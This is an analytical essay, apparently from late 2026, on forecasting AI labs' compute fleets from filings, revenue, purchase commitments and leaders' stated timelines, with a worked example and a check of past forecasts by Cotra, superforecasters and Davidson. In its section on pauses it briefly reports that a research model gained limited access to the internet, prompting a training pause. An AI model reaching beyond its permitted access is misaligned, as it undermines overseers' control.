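The yearly amounts matter more than the total for forecasting the fleet. Of the $900.9 billion, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. The other half is spread over the years to 2045. Anthropic has promised to spend about 1.8 times its third-quarter rate in the first year, and an average of $117 billion a year, or three times that rate, from then until the end of 2030.

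These amounts are large but would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. Suppose its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, other costs stayed at about $23 billion a year, and it bought only the compute it had promised to buy. It would lose about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion in each later year. The $146.6 billion it could draw on would cover these losses until about the middle of 2029.

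Its customers have promised far less in return. Kahn reports that at the end of June they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and that they can mostly cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to see because it has not published a comparable filing. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast that the company's data centre capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

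### Stated beliefs beside dated purchases

Dario Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a data center" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In February 2026, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as fast as he had expected, and that his hunch was still that this would arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027, give or take a year or two. Anthropic's purchases did change over that period.

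| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $9 billion | $50 billion for US data centres, starting in Texas and New York |
| April 2026 | About $30 billion | More than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years; 3.5 GW of Google's chips for 2027–2031 |
| May 2026 | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $45 billion from SpaceX by May 2029 |
| End of September 2026 | About $68 billion | $895 billion in all commitments |

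The April deals come from a list by the investor site inter.capital. Anthropic's compute bill also rose, from an annual rate of about $3.6 billion at the end of 2024 to nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei reported no change in his expected date, so a change cannot explain this elevenfold rise. Growing revenue is a better explanation. But a lab whose expected date stays fixed can also have reason to buy more over time, because a data centre ordered in 2026 opens closer to that date than one ordered in 2024.

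Amodei said in February that Anthropic was buying enough compute for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, not trillions, because buying more a year too early could bankrupt it. The later filing is consistent with this. Anthropic spent 48 to 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the second and third quarters. At that rate, $117 billion a year of compute supports $200 billion to $245 billion in revenue, and a trillion dollars in revenue would need four to five times as much compute.

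Anthropic may still believe its chief executive's timeline. Most data centres take one or two years to build, so it can still order a great deal of compute for 2029 and 2030, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. The commitments for 2027 are more useful to a forecaster, because there is little time left to add to them.

In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a narrower goal than powerful AI. If "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12 GW at the end of 2027, as Epoch AI supposes, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold a year before. Its growth would therefore slow just before its target date. That capacity would still cost $120 billion to $180 billion a year at the usual price, and faster growth might not be possible because global supply is so tight.

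A leader's stated ambitions can be a poor basis for forecasting a lab's spending on compute. In early 2024, Altman sought $7 trillion, about a thousand times what OpenAI spent on cloud compute that year.

### Did labs move compute from customers to research?

If labs expect powerful AI soon, they should be willing to give up revenue today for faster research. Dylan Patel thinks they already do. He said in August 2026 that labs had put a falling share of their compute into inference over the previous three months. He argued that early in the year, Anthropic's revenue rose sharply even in a month when it added less compute than the month before. Later its compute grew faster, but its monthly revenue gains levelled off. He concluded that more of the new chips must be going to R&D.

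The accounts confirm that revenue gains levelled off. Annualized revenue rose by an average of about $9 billion a month between the first and second quarters, and by about $7 billion a month between the second and third. But his conclusion depends on a quantity that he does not measure. Revenue *R* is the fleet *F*, times the share *i* that serves customers, times the revenue *ρ* from each megawatt that serves them:

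$$R=\rho\, i\, F$$

Slower growth in *R* and faster growth in *F* imply a fall in *i* only if *ρ* held steady. Several things could have lowered *ρ* or kept customers away. The $600 million in price cuts and discounts that Nolan reports explains little, since revenue would have grown by 52% without them instead of 47%. Mowshowitz gives other reasons: users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, its Fable model had a data retention problem, OpenAI's Astra impressed people, and demand may be seasonally weak in the third quarter. Patel himself says that labs were holding back their best models, which would also slow sales.

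Anthropic's fleet may not have grown faster than its revenue either. Its compute bill rose by 77% between the two quarters, but much of the increase came from short-term compute that cost two to three times the usual price. If such compute made up $1 billion of the second-quarter bill, the amount of compute rose by only 33% to 45%, while revenue rose by 47%. These rough numbers give no sign that inference's share of the fleet fell, though it could have fallen if each megawatt of inference earned more.

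Anthropic's costs over a longer period support Patel better than his own argument does. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, up 135% in a year, while its revenue rose by 1,300%. It therefore spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for R&D compute and infrastructure, but that figure probably includes salaries or other research costs, because it exceeds the $8.9 billion that Downing reports for the company's whole compute bill.

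If the $2.4 billion was all compute, inference took about 27% of the total. A year earlier, it had taken between 35% and 59%. That range comes from Anthropic's spending per dollar of revenue at the time, which was $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 and about $1.48 in the third. The third-quarter figure follows from growth rates in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026), which reports that revenue rose by 1,127% and compute costs by 382% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

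The 27% is well below Patel's 40%. It also implies that Anthropic earned $68 million to $102 million a year from each megawatt of inference, more than his highest figure of $50 million. Anthropic may therefore count some inference, such as serving free users, under another heading. But unless it changed how it classifies these costs, inference's share probably did fall over the year.

A lab may not have chosen to shift compute toward R&D. Amodei says that a lab decides how much compute to buy, but how it divides that compute then depends on demand. If customers want less than the lab expected, the leftover chips go to research. If he is right, a rising R&D share could result from disappointing sales, and a forecaster could mistake it for a sign that the lab strongly expects powerful AI soon.

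That account does not fit the first half of 2026. Demand far exceeded what Anthropic had planned for, and it was limiting customers' use at peak hours, yet most of its compute still went to R&D. It earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent serving customers. An additional dollar spent that way would have earned less, and some research chips may not have suited inference, but Anthropic evidently passed up a lot of revenue to keep its research going. It also kept adding SpaceX capacity in September and October, after its growth had slowed.

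This is the best available evidence that a lab will pay heavily for R&D compute, but it doesn't show that the lab does so because it expects powerful AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A lab that only wanted to keep its customers would also have to spend heavily on its next model.

Dwarkesh Patel asked whether investors would let labs move compute from customers to training once the labs were public companies. In his example, a lab with 20 GW moves 2 GW to training and gives up $200 billion a year, assuming each gigawatt earns $100 billion. Dylan Patel expects executives and boards to choose training. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, so their beliefs should influence how it divides its compute more than the market's beliefs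 do.

### Why the record cannot isolate belief

Over roughly the year in which Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion by early June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A lab with more revenue can pay for more compute, and one with a higher valuation can raise more money while selling a smaller stake. Rivals were also buying more compute. Each of these would have raised spending even if nobody had changed their mind about powerful AI.

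The numbers for the year to the third quarter of 2026 show how little the record settles. Suppose compute spending rises with revenue to the power *c*, and everything else, belief included, multiplies it by *B*. Revenue rose 12.3-fold and compute spending 4.8-fold, so

$$B=\frac{4.8}{12.3^{\,c}}$$

If *c* is 0.63, revenue explains the whole increase in spending and *B* is one. If *c* is 0.4, something else raised spending 1.8-fold. Wachter and Wachter's formula gives the same increase when firms go from ruling out a 2.7-fold jump to giving it a 50% chance. If *c* is one, spending would normally keep pace with revenue, so something held it down by 60%. A chip shortage could have done that, since Anthropic wanted more chips than it could get. Nobody knows *c*, and one company's figures for one year aren't enough to work out both *c* and *B*.

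The causes also reinforce one another. Fast-growing revenue is evidence that AI is becoming more capable, so it raises expectations of powerful AI. Higher expectations raise labs' share prices, which helps them fund more compute, and more compute leads to better models and more revenue. Some deals combine investment with compute purchases. In April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

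Lack of money does not seem to have limited Anthropic's spending on compute in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). The limit was probably the supply of compute or Anthropic's own caution about long commitments. Its spending in 2026 is therefore better evidence of how cautious it is when it has plenty of money than of how its spending responds to money.

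### Comparisons that would help

If two labs had similar revenue and the one that expected powerful AI sooner consistently bought more compute, its expectations would be a likely reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious labs to compare, but the result depends on how one measures revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 as $13.1 billion, so OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud compute came to about $1.25 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $1.48 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of that year, which makes it the less cautious of the two by this measure. But Anthropic's revenue then grew twelvefold in a year, and its spending was small compared with the revenue it was about to earn. OpenAI also had to serve far more free users.

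Meta pays for its data centres with advertising revenue. Its capex is set to rise about 3.5-fold from 2024 to 2026, almost the same multiple as Alphabet's, although Alphabet has a large cloud business with AI companies as customers. This suggests that a company can expand this fast without AI revenue of its own. But Meta also uses AI to choose posts and advertisements, and Dylan Patel says Meta can rent out chips it does not need, so its leaders could have spent this much without expecting powerful AI.

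The most informative purchases would be those made just after a lab got an internal result, before customers, investors or rivals knew of it. The result could not yet have affected revenue or share prices, so any unusual purchase would probably reflect changed beliefs inside the lab. A forecaster could list the dates when a lab first saw a much stronger model, then compare its orders over the next two or three months with those of a similar lab that had seen nothing new.

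Early 2026 comes close to being a clear case of a lab buying more compute because its expectations rose. Dylan Patel said in August that the best model in the world had finished training in February, and Anthropic signed its multi-gigawatt deals with Amazon and Google in April. But Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, which would have been reason enough to sign, and the negotiations may have begun before February. Outsiders can rarely find out when such negotiations began because, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, Anthropic's two largest suppliers report its deals only as part of a larger total.

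### Pauses, held-back models and calls to slow down

A lab that expects powerful AI soon may also become more worried about losing control of it, and so use less compute rather than more, as assumed so far. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

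Neither pause wasted much of the year's compute. Patel estimates that a lab uses a tenth of its compute to develop the final model. If the September pause had left all of that idle for 11 days, OpenAI would have lost 0.3% of a year's compute. Even if both pauses had stopped all R&D, the loss would have been about 4%. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the chips could serve customers or run other experiments during the pauses.

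The pauses also did not affect the size of the fleet. OpenAI rents most of its chips on multi-year contracts, and a two-week pause neither ends those contracts nor stops new data centres from opening. A fleet that quadruples every year grows by about 5% in two weeks, so a delayed run can restart with slightly more chips than before.

Labs also held back finished models. In August, Patel complained that OpenAI had not released Astra, or even let most of its own staff use it, and that Anthropic was holding back the successor to Mythos. OpenAI has since released Astra. Holding back a model frees the chips that would have served it to customers, and the lab can use them for research or to serve older models. Patel expects that in a fast takeoff a lab might keep its best model about six months ahead of what it sells, partly for safety and partly to stay ahead of rivals. That would leave the lab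 more compute for R&D.

Holding models back could eventually shrink the fleet too, because the two leading labs would lose some of the extra revenue per megawatt that lets them outbid everyone else for chips. Patel thinks this could keep them from reaching a combined 100 GW in 2028. The effect would appear a year or more after the decision, so forecasters would not see it in the months after a pause.

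Lab leaders now ask more of governments and of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the end of that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would restrict what models can do rather than how many chips a lab owns.

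Anthropic's stated purchase commitments rose by $5.5 billion between the two November versions of its filing. Mowshowitz reads the October version to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

If labs delayed their runs but kept buying chips, headroom would grow. A lab whose fleet quadruples each year would have about 40% more compute after a 90-day wait, and could use all of it in the next run. A rule that also limited purchases would prevent this, but none of these proposals includes such a limit.

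## A worked forecast, and a check against earlier ones

To show how the parts of the estimate fit together, this example uses an invented lab with a 5 GW fleet. The lab uses 3 GW for R&D, including 0.5 GW for its largest run, and 2 GW for inference. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for fleets of about this size by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, about the same 60/40 split. The invented lab pays $12.5 million per megawatt a year, the middle of the usual range, so its compute costs $62.5 billion a year. Each megawatt of inference earns $50 million a year, for a total of $100 billion.

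In this forecast, no capacity ordered earlier arrives in the first year. A real lab would have such orders, but leaving them out isolates the effect of a new decision.

### Next month: reallocation

If the lab cuts inference from 40% of its fleet to 10%, its R&D compute rises from 3 to 4.5 GW, a headroom of 1.5x. If it can use half the fleet for a single training run, its largest run grows from 0.5 to 2.5 GW, a headroom of 5x.

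The lab could enlarge the run without dropping any customers, but that would leave only 0.5 GW for experiments, down from 2.5 GW. Cutting inference as well would leave 2 GW for experiments, but would cost about $12.5 billion in revenue over a two-month run. In the model where software progress depends on compute to the power 0.45, the lab loses about one month of progress with 0.5 GW for experiments and about 0.2 months with 2 GW, so cutting inference saves about 0.8 months. A lab might accept that price if it expected powerful AI within the year, but almost certainly wouldn't if it expected powerful AI in ten years.

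### Within a year: renting, and a change of belief

Suppose the lab can rent 1 GW at $25 million per megawatt per year. This would cost $25 billion a year and bring the fleet to 6 GW. The lab would pay 40% more for 20% more compute. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Renting would therefore cost more than building after about 19 months, but a new data centre would probably not open in time to help this year.

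Now suppose the lab's leaders and funders raise their odds that powerful AI will arrive in the next year from 10% to 50%. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, with a 2.7-fold jump in productivity, desired capital rises about 1.6-fold. If the lab wanted 5 GW before, it now wants about 7.8 GW:

$$D=\min\{6,\;7.8\}=6\text{ GW}$$

Supply decides the outcome.

The 7.8 GW figure assumes the usual price, though. At the new odds, one more megawatt is worth about $17 million a year by the formula, less than the $25 million rent. Even a tenfold jump would raise that value only to about $26 million, enough to justify the first part of the rental. A lab in this position rents the whole gigawatt only if it was already short of compute, as Anthropic was in 2026. If a megawatt of inference can still earn close to $50 million, the rental pays for itself once customers use the rented chips.

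### By the end of 2029: the budget

Over three years, supply limits the lab much less. Most of what the lab orders now would arrive in 2028 and 2029, when Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 165 GW. If the lab gets a fifth of that, it could have 38 GW by the end of 2029.

To estimate what it would pay for, suppose its revenue grows *G*-fold a year and it keeps spending the same share of revenue on compute at the same price. A change in belief multiplies the result by *B*. After *t* years the lab would pay for

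$$W(t)=5\,B\,G^{t}\text{ GW}$$

If revenue grows 50% a year, the lab would pay for 17 GW at the old odds and 26 GW at the new odds, where *B* is 1.56.

| GW | Next month | Within a year | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have | 5 | 6 | 38 |
| Would pay for at 10% odds | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Would pay for at 50% odds | 7.8 | 7.8 | 26 |
| Conditional deployment at 50% odds | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| What decides | Supply | Supply | Budget |

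The first two columns leave out revenue growth, but including it would only make supply a tighter limit. The change of belief adds at most 1 GW within a year and 9 GW by 2029, bringing the 2029 total to 26 GW. That would cost about $330 billion a year, nearly all of the lab's $340 billion in revenue, so its funders would have to pay for almost everything else. If the funders' own expectations hadn't changed, the lab might have to settle for close to 17 GW.

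Supply would again be the limit if revenue grew more than 1.7-fold a year. Real labs seem to be limited by supply for now. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The companies that build the data centres are closer to their financial limits. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of the five largest would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need to borrow or use savings to keep building at the same pace.

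### Ranges instead of single values

Three of the inputs determine the headroom for the largest run: the fleet, the share of it that can train together, and the size of the run today. An outsider might know the fleet to within a factor of 1.25 and each of the others to within a factor of 1.6. When independent inputs multiply or divide, a forecaster can combine their error factors *f* through their logarithms:

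$$\ln f=\sqrt{(\ln 1.25)^2+(\ln 1.6)^2+(\ln 1.6)^2}\approx 0.70$$

This gives a combined uncertainty of about a factor of two, so the headroom of five becomes a range of 2.5 to 10. Perfect knowledge of the fleet would reduce that factor only from 2.02 to 1.94. Learning how large the current run is and how many sites can train together would improve the forecast more.

The lower of two limits determines the size of the 2029 fleet, so it is easier to change one input at a time. The ranges in this table are judgements.

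| Input | Range (central value) | Fleet at the end of 2029 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of revenue | 1.2- to 2.2-fold (1.5) | 13 to 38 |
| Effect of belief on desired compute | 1.0- to 3.0-fold (1.56) | 17 to 38 |
| Price per megawatt a year | $20 million to $10 million ($12.5 million) | 16 to 33 |
| Lab's share of new compute in 2028–29 | 10% to 25% (20%) | 21.5 to 26 |
| New compute worldwide in 2028–29 | 120 to 200 GW (165) | 26 to 26 |

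Revenue growth and belief matter most, and both would lead to a fleet well above 38 GW if supply allowed it. World supply makes no difference within its range because the budget runs out first. For next year's fleet, the ranking is nearly reversed. The fleet would range from 5.3 GW if the lab could rent 0.3 GW to 7.5 GW if it could rent 2.5 GW. Belief would matter only if plenty of compute were for rent and the expected jump were small.

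Using only central values also gives too high an average, because extra supply or demand adds nothing when the other is the limit. Suppose supply is equally likely to be 4 or 8 GW, and the lab is equally likely to want 4 or 12 GW. The averages are 6 and 8 GW, so the forecast would be the smaller, 6 GW. But the lab gets 4 GW in three of the four equally likely cases and 8 GW in the other, an average of 5 GW.

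### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same chips for two labs. Clawdbytes (2026) describes Anthropic's rental of all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, but adds that xAI keeps the compute for its own models. Accepting both statements would count those chips twice. In a worldwide tally, the error can show up by pushing the total above the number of chips sold. A double count of this size can easily go unnoticed in a total for the labs alone, because the five largest labs have less than half of the world's compute. It is safer to list the big sites by name and assign each to one user. The owner's financial accounts also help, because a company that earns rent from a site is not using all of it.

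A price far out of line with other deals often points to a similar mismatch, where the money and the chips cover different sites. For example, Anthropic's first SpaceX agreements cost up to $15 billion a year and covered Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Dividing that sum by the chips in Colossus 1 alone gives $5.70 per H100e-hour, compared with about $3.20 when the Colossus 2 chips in the agreements are included.

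Forecasters also confuse the stock of chips with the number added each year. If additions grow *G*-fold a year and no chips retire, the stock at the end of a year is

$$\frac{\text{stock}}{\text{additions that year}}=\frac{G}{G-1}$$

If the stock of compute triples each year, it is 1.5 times the latest year's additions. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 was about 9% of all the compute that chipmakers had sold by then, but 13% of what they sold that year. If a lab's calculated share of compute doesn't fit its share of the world's power, the calculation may have divided by the wrong one of these totals.

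Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* points out a subtler version of this error, which involves growth rates. When production starts growing faster, the stock's growth rate takes time to catch up. Suppose annual additions to the stock have been growing by 25% a year and then start to double every year. The stock grows only 1.4-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. Applying the new growth rate to the stock straight away would therefore give a forecast that is far too high.

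Announced capacity is often many times what is running. Clawdbytes gives a target of about 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2, but the part that was certainly running at the end of 2025 had about 250,000. A forecaster who counts announced capacity as running can usually catch the error by checking the compute bill. If the forecaster credited the invented lab with another 5 GW that was still under construction, the lab should be paying about $125 billion a year, twice what it pays.

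Forecasts made one lab at a time tend to leave out the other bidders. If three labs each plan to rent the same gigawatt, three separate forecasts will count it three times. If the labs split it equally, the invented lab's fleet would reach 5.3 GW instead of 6 GW. Forecasters can catch this error by adding up the forecasts for all the labs, or by checking whether a forecast has demand jumping while the rent stays the same.

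### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimated when someone could afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The estimate required a forecast of how much developers would spend on a single training run.

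Hadshar sets out Cotra's assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost would double every two years until 2040. Cotra derived this rate from what companies might pay for a whole project and what share would go to the final run. After 2040, growth would slow until spending reached a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she expected to grow 3% a year. Cotra has accepted 2.5 years as a fair summary of the doubling time from 2025 onward. At these rates, spending would reach the cap in the 2040s.

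The most expensive 2025 training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated its cost in two ways, one based on wear on the chips and the price of electricity, and got $490 million both times. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was therefore too high by a factor of two, or about 2.5 after inflation, since her figure was in 2020 dollars. In a 2022 update, she had become less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025. Her conservative forecast had been $300 million.

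Cotra's figure also covered runs that no lab had made public, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much as the public ones. Nobody can rule out such a run in 2025. Pretraining Mythos took 200 MW for about two months, which costs $330 million to $500 million at the usual price. If reinforcement learning took at least as much compute, as Dwarkesh Patel suspected, the total was $700 million to $1 billion or more. The billion-dollar run she forecast therefore probably happened within about a year of her date.

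Her growth rate after 2025 looks too low so far. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (range 2.0 to 3.1), or a doubling every nine or ten months. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds roughly tenfold growth since GPT-4 in 2023, or a doubling about once a year. At the lower rate, doubling every 2.5 years, $1 billion in 2025 becomes $4 billion in 2030, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million gives $39 billion.

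### The tournament's $35 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and the upper end of their 90% range was $70 million.

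Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already cost $192 million in 2023, according to Nana Bianca's *Charted*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which trained mainly in 2024, may have cost more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs that year cost about $500 million in total, so no single run can have cost more than that. The superforecasters, looking only about two years ahead, were therefore too low by a factor of between 5 and 14.

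Their longer forecast was further off. Hadshar derives a doubling time of 8.4 years from the medians for 2024 and 2050, which implies that the most expensive training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. Grok 4 cost more than that to train in 2025.

Many participants started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Those with low forecasts argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million, that growth could not last and that large companies were cutting costs. The tournament's experts gave higher forecasts, about a factor of ten closer to Cotra's, though few specialised in AI.

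Part of the gap between Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' comes from different assumptions about whether companies and investors would believe in transformative AI. Cotra assumed that companies would see the value of building it. In a survey at the end of the tournament, which defined transformative AI as causing world output to rise more than 15% above its previous peak in one year, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that it would arrive by 2070. Someone with that view has little reason to expect investors to pay for enormous training runs. Nobody asked the superforecasters how much labs would spend if they expected powerful AI soon, so their low figure was not a forecast for that case.

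When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the chance that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of the drop than any other input.

The superforecasters would have done better by extending a trend, if they had chosen the right one. Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020. If that cost had grown 2.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI later measured, it would have reached about $170 million in 2024. But Hadshar also cites an analysis that found a doubling time of six months, which would have led to $1.3 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from the tournament with known answers and reports that individual forecasters failed to beat trend extrapolation. The median of their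 answers was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend.

### Davidson's growth in chips

Davidson's range for growth in world spending after the "wake-up" is 10% to 40%, measured in chips rather than dollars. This means that spending multiplies by 1.1 to 1.5 each year.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Part of that growth came from better chips, and if each chip improved 1.3- to 1.6-fold, the number of chips grew 1.6- to 2.0-fold. As a continuously compounded rate, which Davidson uses, that is 49% to 69% a year, and even the low end is above his range.

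Davidson might fairly reply that this is not the growth he was forecasting. He noted in his report that the market for AI chips was already growing at about 30% a year, but gave that figure little weight because the growth probably came from making fewer chips of other kinds. That shift has continued and is now mostly over. Dylan Patel forecasts that the power of newly installed AI chips will grow at a continuous rate of 51% in 2027, 34% in 2028 and about 31% in 2029, which would bring growth back inside Davidson's range within two years. Nobody can say exactly when the "wake-up" happened, or whether it is over.

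| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $490 million for the costliest known run |
| Cotra, doubling time from 2025 | 2 to 2.5 years | About one year, measured from 2023 to 2026 |
| Superforecasters, largest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $192 million to $500 million |
| Superforecasters, doubling time from 2024 | 8.4 years | About one year, measured from 2023 to 2026 |
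| Davidson, yearly growth in chips after "wake-up" | 1.1- to 1.5-fold | 1.6- to 2.0-fold in the latest year |

The outcomes in this table are uncertain. Charted puts GPT-4's cost at $79 million, but Poleg's figure of tenfold growth implies roughly $50 million if Grok 4 still holds the record. Some estimates use chip rental prices and others use depreciation on chips the lab owns, and this choice can change the estimate for one run by a factor of 1.5 or more.

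### How wide a new forecast should be

Forecasts a few months ahead can be very accurate. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five largest data centre builders would spend $155.1 billion on capex in the first quarter, and it later reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that they had spent $156.1 billion. When it made the projection, the companies had already placed most of the orders for that spending.

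Errors in a forecast growth rate compound over time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and on chip prices, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. As a result, they expected the effective compute behind the best AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, which makes a difference of more than 200-fold after five years. The retrospective also quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for its main inputs.

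A rough rule for the error factor *f* of a forecast *t* years ahead is

$$f(t)=m\,g^{t}$$

Here *m* is the error in today's figure and *g* is the yearly error in growth, both expressed as factors. Epoch AI's intervals suggest an *m* of up to 1.4 for OpenAI's fleet and 1.6 for DeepMind's. For *g*, Cotra's $1 billion forecast was off by a factor of about 1.15 a year over five years, and Davidson's central estimate by 1.3 to 1.6. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year was off by a factor of two in 2025. The superforecasters were off by more than a factor of two in each year.

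With *m* at 1.4 and *g* at 1.5, the range is the central estimate multiplied and divided by about 2 for one year ahead, 5 for three years and 10 for five years. Those ranges would have covered every case except the superforecasters', so they are probably a little narrow for a 90% interval. Even Dylan Patel's well-informed forecast of each leading lab's fleet at the end of 2027 rose by 50% to 75% in five months.

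Applying the rule to the invented lab's forecast of 26 GW at the end of 2029 gives a range of about 5 to 130 GW. Physical supply rules out the top of that range, because the lab would have only 55 GW even if it got a quarter of 200 GW of new compute. That leaves 5 to 55 GW, which still covers everything from no growth to elevenfold growth in three years.

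## The data that would narrow the estimates

A lab's own planners know most of the inputs to this forecast. Outsiders have to piece them together, and some are much harder to find than others.

| Input | What is public | How good it is | Who holds the rest | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | OpenAI's power at three year-ends; outside estimates for other labs | Within a factor of 1.4 for OpenAI, 1.6 for DeepMind | Labs and their suppliers | About yearly |
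| Split by use | Anthropic's costs; leaked spending for OpenAI | Fair for dollars, poor for chips | Labs | Quarterly at best |
| Size and site of the largest run | Remarks in interviews; estimates from satellite images | Within a factor of about two for GPT-4.5 | The lab | Rare |
| Contract length and exit terms | Anthropic's yearly totals and some notice periods | Good for Anthropic, poor for other labs | Labs and cloud companies | With each filing |
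| Spare capacity at cloud firms | Rents for chips; a few large deals | Poor | Cloud companies | Often for rents, rarely for capacity |
| Cash and borrowing limits | Cash and credit lines | Good for cash, poor for what lenders would add | Banks and investors | Quarterly |
| Beliefs of those who decide | Essays and interviews | Poor | Leaders, boards and investors | Irregular |

When a fleet quadruples in a year, a rough estimate from last month can be more useful than a careful one from last year. A forecaster who had only Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could easily be wrong by a factor of two a year later.

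### What accounts and filings show

Filings are the most reliable source on money, because a company that misstates its accounts faces legal penalties. Anthropic's filing disclosed its cash, its yearly commitments and the notice period in its SpaceX agreements. Filings are much less useful for counting chips. Nvidia wrote in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" brought it a meaningful amount of revenue by renting Nvidia chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but cannot tell whether the amount was more than a tenth of Nvidia's revenue.

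Cloud companies report capital spending every quarter but define it differently. Wachter and Wachter note that Microsoft and Meta include some lease payments that Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle leave out. Oracle's figure also omits chips that its customers supply. The usual five-company total leaves out xAI and four smaller data centre owners, which together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Including them would add 8% and 10% to the totals for those years. These gaps are small compared with a total that doubles in a year. The accounts also rarely show which lab uses which data centre, which is a bigger problem for this forecast.

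### Sites and leaks

Satellite images show how far construction has got, how much cooling equipment a site has, and whether it has its own power plant. Generator permits often state capacity, sometimes long before the generators run. Together, the images and permits give a rough upper limit on a site's power and a likely opening date. They do not show which chips are inside or whether those chips are used to train a model or serve customers, so a forecaster still needs company statements or leaks.

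Leaks can include figures that appear in no filing, but the source may have a stake in those figures, as OpenAI did in its investor memo about Anthropic. Epoch AI checked the memo's figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic against Amazon's statement that it had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW went to Trainium2, Anthropic was using 58% of those chips. That share is plausible because Anthropic is by far Amazon's largest outside customer for Trainium2.

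Other checks are weaker than they look. Epoch AI took its figure for Anthropic's 2025 R&D compute, $4.1 billion, from an article in The Information. The same article gave Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, as 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. Together, the two amounts equal the $6.8 billion cloud bill that The Information had reported. But all these figures may come from one set of company documents, in which case the match does not independently confirm them.

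### What evaluators inside the labs can see and publish

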